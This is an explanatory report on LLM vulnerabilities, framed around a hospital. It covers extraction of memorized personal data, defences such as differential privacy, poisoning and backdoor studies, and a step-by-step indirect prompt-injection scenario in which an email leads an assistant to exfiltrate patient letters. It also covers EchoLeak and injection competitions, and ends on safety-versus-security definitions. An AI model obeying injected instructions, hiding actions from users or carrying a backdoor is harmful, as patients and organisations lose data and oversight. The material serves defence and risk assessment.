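Counting the attempts needed to extract a text can also exaggerate the danger. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) reports text that a model had clearly memorized but would produce with a probability of about 10⁻²¹ per attempt, so getting it with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The paper proposes calling text extractably memorized only if the model is more likely to produce it than comparable text outside its training data, and if a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce it.

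### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues showed that large language models can reveal memorized training data by extracting some from GPT-2. Researchers had extracted data from small language models before 2020, but many assumed that large ones were safe because they saw each text only a few times. The team generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 that looked memorized, and searched for these on the web. OpenAI, which had made GPT-2, checked them against the training data. Of the 1,800, 604 contained memorized text, including 32 with contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses.

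A third of the candidates proved to be memorized, but this figure does not measure how much of GPT-2's ordinary output is memorized, because the researchers had picked the most suspicious samples. All the data came from public web pages, but some of those pages had since removed the text, so the model was reproducing information no longer available at its source. The study also provided early evidence on how repetition affects memorization. In one document that listed many web addresses, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every address in the researchers' sample that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none. Medical records could repeat a person's details that often, since a patient with a chronic illness could easily have 33 letters.

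Nasr and colleagues then tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold as gpt-3.5-turbo. They compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact copies of at least 50 tokens. With an established prompting method, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to such copies, compared with 0.85% for a presumably similar OpenAI model outside the chat format. But they then found an attack, specific to that chatbot, that made it produce training data about 150 times as often. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages.

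They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal data and found memorized examples in 16.9%. These outputs came from an attack, so ordinary users would have seen far less. The count includes web addresses and does not separate private people from businesses. The more lasting result is that training the model to act as a chatbot had hidden the memorized text without removing it, and the usual test for memorization had missed the text. OpenAI had 90 days to respond before publication.

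### Why books are a poor guide to telephone numbers

Some newer models can reproduce most of a book almost word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each book they could extract this way from four commercial models between August and September 2025. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT runs needed a jailbreak, but the others did not. But the researchers tried eleven books under copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

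Cooper and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, and compared each book from its training data with a later book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 queries would extract only 12.3% word for word, so the rest of the memorized text was in the weights but impractical to extract.

These results prove that large commercial models can store long texts and that their safeguards don't always prevent the texts from being extracted. They don't measure how often this happens with private data. A famous novel appears across the web in copies and quotations, whereas Mrs Okafor's number may be in only one set of letters. Anyone can look up the novel's first sentence, use it as a prompt, and then use each extracted page to help get the next. Nobody outside the hospital is likely to have the opening of her letter.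 Results on code often have the same problem, because standard licences and popular snippets appear in thousands of projects.

Memorization of personal data is also hard to measure, because a model that completes "anna.schmidt@" with the name of a clinic mentioned two lines earlier may only be guessing from context. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages on models with public training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 0.23% of telephone numbers when given the 100 tokens before each number. Almost all of these hits came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed only at the end. When the prompt contained the owner's name but not the text around the number, the hit rate was below 0.01%. Eight membership inference methods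 did little better than chance.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated the leakage of personal data. Their conclusion is convincing for older models and ordinary web pages. But a correct answer to an easy prompt can still come from memory, and the exact-match tests used greedy decoding, so they would have missed a number that comes out once in 1,000 tries. The results also come from pretraining, where a private person's number may occur once among billions of documents. The hospital, by contrast, trained on a small set of letters, probably several times, and many of them contained the same number.

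The best way to distinguish memorization from guessing is to compare a model's results on passages it was trained on with its results on similar passages it wasn't. Cooper and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 32B model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data and about 1.84% of those written after its training. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore correct guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A telephone number is also short, but its digits are much harder to predict than the end of a sentence, so a correct number is better evidence of memorization than a correct phrase of the same length, unless the prompt already contains most of the number.

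The hospital could apply the same idea by holding back some letters from training. It would compute how probable the model finds each patient's number, given the text before it, and compare Mrs Okafor's number with N numbers from the held-back letters. The formula that Cooper and colleagues use is

(1 + the number of held-back scores at least as high as hers) / (N + 1).

If her number scores above all 999 held-back numbers, the result is 1/1,000. A number the model had never seen would score that high only one time in 1,000, as long as the two groups of letters are otherwise alike.

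### Models trained on real hospital records

The closest experiment to event C comes from a hospital in Munich. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to write follow-up treatment plans, using 26,306 German discharge reports. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it generated the name.

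The fine-tuned models seldom produced the correct name. Llama 3.2 1B got one name right before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, its correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, but each set covered only 15 different names. The larger Llama 3.1 8B got 13 right before fine-tuning and 8 afterwards. The original models had presumably never seen these private records, so their correct answers must mostly be guesses, perhaps helped by names that were common or had already appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning did not improve much on these guesses.

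A looser test, which counted any name from the records even if it belonged somewhere else, gave mixed results. For Llama 3.2 3B, the number of different names rose from 558 to 1,236, which suggests that fine-tuning made the model produce more of what was in the records. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 1,002 to 310. An attacker who got such a list would also have trouble telling patients' names from doctors' names or from common names the model made up.

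Repetition mattered less than in the pretraining studies. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only after the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of the training steps) about tenfold. This is probably because training rewarded the models for good follow-up plans, and the names appeared only in the input text. The hospital in event C is training its model to write letters. If the training letters contain telephone numbers, the model is rewarded directly for reproducing the digits, and leaks could well be more common than in Munich.

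### What the defences cost

Removing duplicates is the easiest defence. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), it can cut memorization in pretraining by up to a factor of ten and even improve the model. But it works on repeated passages, and the hospital's letters to Mrs Okafor have only her details in common, so software that looks for duplicate letters would keep them all.

*Filtering* removes the details themselves. Before training, the hospital can replace each telephone number with a placeholder and have ordinary software fill in the real number when it prints the letter. This is probably the best option for event C, since the model doesn't need the number. Telephone numbers are fairly easy to find because they have a regular format. Names are harder, and Szep and colleagues needed search patterns, an LLM and manual checks to find the personal details in their reports.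 Filtering mostly takes staff time, so it is practical for a hospital's own letters but not for a developer training on the whole web. It also misses less obvious clues, such as a rare disease and the name of a small village in the same letter.

*Output filters* check an answer before the user sees it. The hospital could block any answer that contains a patient's number, but it would need an up-to-date list of the numbers, which is itself worth stealing. The filter would also have to let a number through when a doctor has a good reason to ask for it. *Language Model Behavior* reports that when developers stop a model from copying text exactly, slightly altered copies become more likely. A filter that looks only for exact matches could therefore miss a patient's number written with different spacing.

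*Unlearning* means training a finished model further so that it no longer produces certain text. The hospital has to know what it wants the model to forget, and the extra training can damage other abilities. The model may also still produce the information in other languages. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, cite earlier work in which a fact that researchers had deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. In their own experiments, they translated prompts from English web pages into four languages, and models still produced some of the email addresses, social media names and telephone numbers from the English originals. Some of the addresses may have been guessable from names that stay the same in translation, so the telephone numbers are better evidence of memorization. A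 hospital that tests whether its model has forgotten something should therefore test in every language its patients and staff use.

The hospital can remove the data from a fine-tuned model more reliably by discarding the fine-tuned weights and repeating the fine-tuning from the original model without the letters in question. This takes far less computation than repeating the pretraining, but it won't help if the number was already in the original model.

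*Differential privacy* is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. At each training step, the software limits how much any one record can change the weights and then adds random noise. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

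Let D contain a letter with Mrs Okafor's number, and let D′ be the same data without the letter. The inequality limits how much the letter can raise the probability of any result, including the model revealing her number. If ε and δ are both 0, the letter makes no difference. Larger values allow more difference, and δ is a small allowance added to the one set by ε.

Suppose a model that never saw the letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing her number somewhere in 1,000 answers, which is roughly the chance of guessing seven digits in 1,000 tries. Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8, with δ = 0.00001. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a model trained on the letter has at most about a 0.075% chance of producing the number. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the limit rises to almost 30%. The real chance may be far lower, but a limit of 30% would give a hospital little basis for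 reassuring its patients.

The guarantee also covers one record at a time. If each letter is a record and Mrs Okafor has twelve letters, ε for all twelve together is twelve times as large. An ε of 2 becomes 24, a limit too high to rule anything out. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues likewise noted that differential privacy does not stop a model from memorizing text that has many copies in its training data. The hospital would need to treat all of a patient's letters as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

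Noise makes the model worse at its task, by an amount that varies widely. When Szep and colleagues trained a model to extract facts from 2,553 pathology reports, differential privacy with ε = 6 lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.55. On the much larger set of discharge reports, the 1B model's average score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. When the first letter was supplied, the average number of names it got right fell from about 46 to 27. The original model had got 25 right without seeing any of the reports, and differential privacy can't be expected to prevent such guesses. It removed nearly all of what fine-tuning had added, although Szep and colleagues describe the reduction as only around 40%.

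They also tried preference training, in which the model learns to prefer text with the personal details masked. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and the discharge reports.

| Training | Task score | Names right, greedy decoding | Names right, 32 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.40 | 13 | 478 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.74 | 8 | 226 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.72 | 13 | 264 |
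| Fine-tuning, then unlearning | 0.64 | 11 | 202 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 0.70 | 0 | 14 |

Preference training looks much the best here, with a modest loss in performance. The trained model gives even fewer names than the original model, so it must have learned to avoid names in general, including those it could have guessed. This helps prevent a nurse from drawing out private data by accident, but it protects less well against a determined outsider. ChatGPT's training had also made it look safe under ordinary tests, until Nasr and colleagues found a way around that training. A hospital that relies on preference training would still have to assume that the weights contain the telephone number, and keep the weights as secure as the letters.

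## Internal vulnerabilities: injected instructions, poisoned data and surrounding software

Some internal vulnerabilities let an outsider change what a system does, for instance by adding text to its training data or putting instructions in an email it reads. Others require no change in behavior, as when a model leaks a telephone number it memorized. Yao and colleagues divide internal vulnerabilities into inherent and non-inherent ones. Inherent vulnerabilities stem from the model's nature and architecture, and include poisoned training data, backdoors and the extraction of memorized text. Non-inherent ones come from the surrounding system, and include side channels and bugs that let an attacker run code on a server (remote code execution).

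The split is useful to the hospital because it suggests who can fix a problem. If the weakness is in the weights, somebody has to retrain the model, whereas programmers can patch the surrounding software without changing it. But Yao and colleagues list prompt injection as non-inherent in their introduction, alongside remote code execution, and as inherent in their main text, alongside jailbreaks.

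### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data can plant a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose someone adds letters to the hospital's fine-tuning set in which a rare phrase always comes before a recommendation for one company's drug. The fine-tuned model would draft normal letters until that phrase came up. Testing the model on ordinary letters would probably miss the backdoor, because testers don't know which phrase to try.

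Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

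The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This is likely because the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns little from clean text about what should follow the trigger, however much clean text there is. But in a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

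Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure, but an attacker would usually want something subtler, such as a wrong dose. The pretraining results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for that. The pretraining experiments also didn't test models with more than 13 billion parameters, and every poisoned document reached the training data, whereas a developer's filters might remove some. In fine-tuning experiments that were closer to a real attack, Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data.

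This matters for the hospital because one employee could easily write 250 letters in a year, and adding more honest letters from other people might not help much. Yao and colleagues' label fits this case fairly well, since the backdoor is in the weights and no software patch will remove it. Even so, the hospital's best protection is a control outside the model, limiting who can add letters to the training set.

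### Bugs around the model

Yao and colleagues cite a study of 51 applications built on LLMs, 16 of which allowed remote code execution. An attacker could write a prompt that led the model to output harmful code, which the application would then run on its own server. Writing code on request is an ordinary use of a model, so the flaw was in the applications, which didn't isolate the code from the rest of the server.

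A side channel reveals information through some by-product of how a system works. Yao and colleagues cite an example involving two of the defences against memorization, removing duplicates and differential privacy. Differential privacy covers one record at a time, but if software removes duplicates first, the presence of one record can determine whether others stay in the training set, so changing one record can change several. A hospital that used both defences could therefore have a weaker privacy guarantee than it thought. The fault would be in how it prepared the data, so using a different model would not fix it.

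### How an email becomes an instruction

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the hospital's assistant writes something that the assistant will later read. An attack by email could go as follows.

1. An outsider emails a doctor. Part of the message is addressed to the assistant, and asks it to find recent patient letters and send them to an outside address.
2. The doctor asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail.
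3. The hospital's software fetches the emails and joins them to the system prompt and the doctor's request, in one sequence of tokens.
4. The model continues the sequence. Usually it writes a summary, but if the attack works, it outputs a request to search the patient letters.
5. The software runs the search with the doctor's access rights and adds the results to the prompt.
6. The model outputs a request to send the letters, and the software sends them.
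7. The doctor gets a summary of the day's mail, which may not mention any of this.

The LLM that reads the server logs in event B is also exposed, since the logs record whatever an intruder types as a user name, even a whole sentence. If that sentence describes the activity as a planned test and the model accepts this, the model may close an alert about a real break-in.

The security team can't keep hostile text out of the logs, because logs are meant to record what intruders do, but it can keep some of that text from reaching the model. A parser that replaces each user name with a placeholder would remove any hostile text in the name, although an analyst may need the real user name to investigate.

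### Whether the fault is in the model or its permissions

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the main argument for blaming the model in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). If programmers use parameterised queries, a database keeps commands and data apart and never runs a visitor's input as a command. An LLM has no such boundary. Developers can label an email as data, but the label is only more text in the same sequence of tokens.

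*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside models. Chat software tags text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages with different tags, so they could learn only the effect of the tags. When the tag and the writing style disagreed, the style had more influence. An email that sounded like the user could therefore register inside the model as the user's own words, even though the software had labelled it correctly.

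The other argument is that the permissions are at fault. A deceived model with no tools can at worst write a bad answer. The letters leave the hospital only because the software runs the model's requests with the doctor's full access. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with lower privileges tricks a program with higher privileges into acting for them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) turns this second view into a formal test. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. For example, a doctor's assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when the doctor is free, so revealing this doesn't count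 against it, but leaking a patient letter would. The test allows for a worst-case model, so an agent can pass even if its model trusts everything it reads.

Both arguments are right about part of the problem, since injected instructions can do much harm only if the model follows them and has broad permissions. It is fair to call the model's susceptibility to these instructions "inherent", but not the theft. David C accepts both points, calling the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advising developers to design systems on the assumption that someone will confuse it. Prompt injection counts as an internal vulnerability on either view, because that heading covers the software as well as the model. The two views disagree about whether to expect a fix from the model's developer or from the hospital, each of which controls only part of the problem.

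### What an attacker needs to steal data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that an attacker needs to steal data through an agent. The agent must have access to private data, read text that could contain the attacker's instructions, and be able to send information out. The third condition is easy to overlook because the agent doesn't need email to meet it. An agent that can load an image from the web or show the user a link can pass data to whoever runs the website.

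Three tools at the hospital might compare as follows.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | What hostile text could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for website visitors | No | Yes | Yes | Give visitors wrong information |
| Log reader that only writes verdicts for the security team | Yes | Yes | No | Hide a break-in |
| Email assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send patient letters to an outsider |

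Only the email assistant meets all three conditions, but hostile text can do harm in the other rows too. The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, whereas an attacker who wants to damage integrity needs only an agent that reads their text and can take consequential actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public competition in which an email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the organisation, but the user misses the deadline.

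A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs, met all three conditions. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could exploit it without the victim clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of an email from an outsider, Copilot's access to the organisation's files, its tendency to follow instructions in text it had retrieved, and a route for data to leave.

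Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product had the weakness, but not that criminals exploited it.

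Specialists disagreed about how to describe the vulnerability CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection, in which software runs an attacker's input as a command. David C warns against this kind of comparison because it may lead people to expect a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide.

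According to Willison, vendors have usually repaired such flaws by blocking the channel through which data escapes, which leaves the model as easy to deceive as before. A year after EchoLeak, researchers disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reports that SearchLeak combined prompt injection with ordinary bugs in the web software and required the victim to click on a link.

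### The system prompt as a weak point

An email agent can also fail without any hidden instructions, by trusting a phishing email written to fool people. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much this depends on the system prompt, which the hospital writes itself. Litvak gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under each of 10 system prompts. In each of the 220,000 trials, the model had to decide whether to go ahead with the links in the email or block them. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when the prompt told it to avoid delays.

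These are the averages over all 11 models for four of the prompts.

| What the prompt emphasised | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% |
| A balance of security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Nothing in particular | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

If the hospital received 10,000 legitimate emails and 100 phishing emails a day, the security prompt would stop 93 of the phishing emails but block 5,700 legitimate ones, and staff would soon demand that it be turned off.

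The average share of phishing let through varied more across the models (64 percentage points, from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 67% for GPT-4o-mini) than across the six basic prompts (48 points). This is evidence against Litvak's conclusion that configuration affected security more than any other factor in the study. The prompt's effect is still useful to know, because the hospital can change the prompt much more easily than the model.

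Litvak then wrote prompts that told the models to rely mainly on one specific sign of phishing. With the best of these, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But it caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails that lacked the sign. The false alarm rate was low partly because hardly any of the legitimate emails in the test showed the sign. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails that did, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them. Narrow instructions also made some good detectors worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell from an average of 94.6% with the basic prompts to 75.4%.

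The emails were synthetic and Litvak left out the slower reasoning models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. More generally, the same instruction can affect models very differently. One permission to override the usual check raised false alarms by 2.6 points in one model and by 65 in another. This weakness is hard to place in either of Yao and colleagues' groups, because it arises from a particular combination of prompt and model. The hospital would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed either one.

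### Training models to resist

Developers train models to ignore instructions in emails, web pages and other outside text. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that tested whether 13 models would follow such instructions, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

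Unlike a typical real attacker, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. This is reasonable given what participants knew, but less so given their skill, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

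Newer models resist these attacks better. In July 2026, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 on attacks from a later round of the competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against the previous Opus model and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between companies is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two Opus models, because the organisers share with each developer the attacks on its own models, and developers may have trained on similar ones. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

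As with extraction, an attacker who can keep trying can succeed even when few attempts work. In a test on coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Someone who can email the hospital every day can also keep trying, although repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C recommends logging an agent's failed requests because an attacker often has to refine an attack before it works.

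A model that resists an injected instruction can still fail to finish its task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was only 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed properly fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. Hostile emails could therefore make the hospital's assistant much less useful even when they fail to steal anything.

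### Filters and limits

A developer can add filters that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. In Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, one layer checks incoming text for injected instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic tested these safeguards on agents using a web browser, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

| Model (with extended thinking) | Scenarios with a successful attack, model alone | With safeguards |
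|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |

The safeguards protected Mythos 5 as well as Opus 5, although Mythos 5 was far easier to deceive without them. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, therefore gives the model too much of the credit. "Solved" is also too strong, because no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

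Filters can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of known attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the known attacks had with no filter.

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be deceived and to limit what it can do when that happens. David C favours fixed rules in ordinary software over attempts to recognise hostile text, and relays a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the hospital's assistant would lose access to patient letters whenever it opened an email from outside.

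Other designs fix the plan in advance. The model sees only the doctor's request and writes a list of steps, such as fetching today's emails, summarising them and showing the summary. A separate copy of the model, with no tools, then reads the emails. Hostile text can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends letters to a stranger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several systems that enforce limits outside the model, including CaMeL; FIDES, which tracks information flow; and Progent, which controls an agent's privileges.

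These limits hold however persuasive the email is and however often the attacker tries, provided that the software enforcing them has no bugs. But they also prevent the agent from doing some useful things. A doctor who says "deal with whatever this email asks for" wants the email to determine the next step, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. Injection also works best on such open requests. On the banking tasks in *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open, and 13.9% when the user had specified it fully.

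For patient letters, the hospital should rely first on limiting what the assistant can do, because a single successful attack by email could expose thousands of patients and no amount of training has brought the success rate to zero. It could let the assistant read outside mail but require a doctor's approval to send anything outside the hospital, and block other ways for data to leave, such as loading images from unknown websites. Limits help less with the log reader, which has to judge text that intruders may have written. A fixed plan can't ensure that it judges correctly, so the hospital has to depend more on a model that resists hostile text and on analysts who check some of the alerts it closes.

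## Where the line between safety and security is drawn

A hospital's language model can leak a patient's telephone number to a nurse who wasn't looking for it, or to an outsider who has queried the model for weeks to get it. Some specialists would call the nurse's case a safety problem and the outsider's a security problem. Others would call both security, and a few use "safety" for nearly everything the hospital worries about. They disagree partly because they use different criteria. Some go by intent, meaning whether anyone set out to do harm. Others go by direction, meaning whether the system harms its surroundings or is harmed by them. Still others go by the form of the problem, meaning whether the defender faces chance or an opponent.

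### How engineers used the two words

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before LLMs existed. In the nuclear industry, safety means preventing accidents, and security means stopping people who want to cause harm. Qi, Huang and colleagues note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that negotiators and treaties dealt with the two separately. The United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries, because explaining its security techniques could have exposed weak points in its own systems.

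Aviation has a similar division. Safety rules cover matters such as the standard of the aircraft and the procedures for flying it, while security covers screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines security as "safeguarding civil aviation against acts of unlawful interference". It defines safety as a state in which the risks of aviation are at an acceptable level. Read literally, that definition would include the risk of a bomb, so even in aviation the separation is based as much on custom as on the definitions.

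Academic definitions of safety and security mostly rely on either intent or direction, according to Bieder and Pettersen Gould in the essay collection *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) combines the two. One axis separates malicious causes from accidental ones. The other distinguishes harm that the environment does to a system, harm that the system does to its environment, and harm that the system does to itself. This gives six combinations, which the hospital could fill in as follows.

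| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| The environment harms the system | An outsider poisons the letters used for fine-tuning | A power cut stops the assistant's server |
| The system harms the environment | The assistant forwards patient letters on an attacker's instructions | The assistant states a wrong dose |
| The system harms itself | One of the assistant's administrators erases its weights | The assistant's own log files fill its disk |

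SEMA is meant to help people see which of these combinations they each have in mind, without requiring them to adopt a particular definition. Suppose one engineer uses "security" for everything in the malicious column and another uses it for everything in the top row. They agree about the poisoned letters and the wrong dose, but not about the power cut or the forwarded letters, and they might not notice the disagreement until something goes wrong. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps of this kind.

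### Accident or attack

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the line by intent. They define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. One of their examples of a safety problem, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, is very close to event D. They would call it a security problem if an attacker had poisoned the training data to skew a diagnosis.

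Their main argument is that accidents and attacks need different tools, which they illustrate with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number she computes from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. As a toy example, suppose the message is a dose of 50 mg and the checksum is the sum of its digits, 5. If noise turns 50 into 80, Bob gets 8 instead of 5 and knows something is wrong.

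The checksum doesn't stop Eve, who intercepts the message and wants to change the dose. She writes 80, computes the new checksum with the same public formula, and sends both. To detect the change, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which Alice computes from the message and a secret key she shares with Bob. Eve can still change the dose, but she can't produce the matching code.

This is a good argument for asking about attackers separately, since a system that passes every test for accidents may have no protection against Eve. It is a weaker argument that the two kinds of tool are separate, because a message authentication code also detects noise. The checksum's advantages are that it takes less computation and needs no key. Other tools for attacks don't help with accidents at all. A lock on the hospital's drug list would keep strangers out, but it wouldn't stop a pharmacist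 who is allowed to edit the list from mistyping a dose.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book that intent matters little for preventing losses. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. The software controlling a centrifuge might speed it up too much because of a bug or because an attacker has fed the software false information. A mechanical speed limiter would protect the centrifuge in both cases.

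The hospital could likewise have ordinary software block any dose above a fixed maximum, whether the error came from a pharmacist or a stranger. But a stranger who can edit the drug list may be able to edit the maximum too, while a single typing error is unlikely to change both. Leveson's method allows for this by having the analyst work out how an accident could happen, then consider what an adversary could fake, block or alter. So Leveson is probably right that one analysis can cover both safety and security, but the analyst still has to think about intent.

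Intent is also hard to establish. When a telephone number appears in the model's answers, the hospital may not know whether the person asking wanted it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which ordinary users try hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that foreseeable malfunctions should not be framed as a cause of "unintended harms". If the hospital knows that its assistant gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and uses it anyway, the next wrong dose is foreseeable even though nobody intends it.

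Some cases can be neither safety failures nor security failures. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accident or losses, and security as freedom from adversarial failures. It also treats a leak of personal information as having no direct safety element, whether or not an adversary caused it. The nurse's version of event C is then not a security failure, because nobody attacked, and not directly a safety failure either. This is an odd result for an accident in which a patient loses her privacy, and it comes from using "safety" in practice to mean physical or financial harm, which is narrower than the definition.

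### Which way the harm goes

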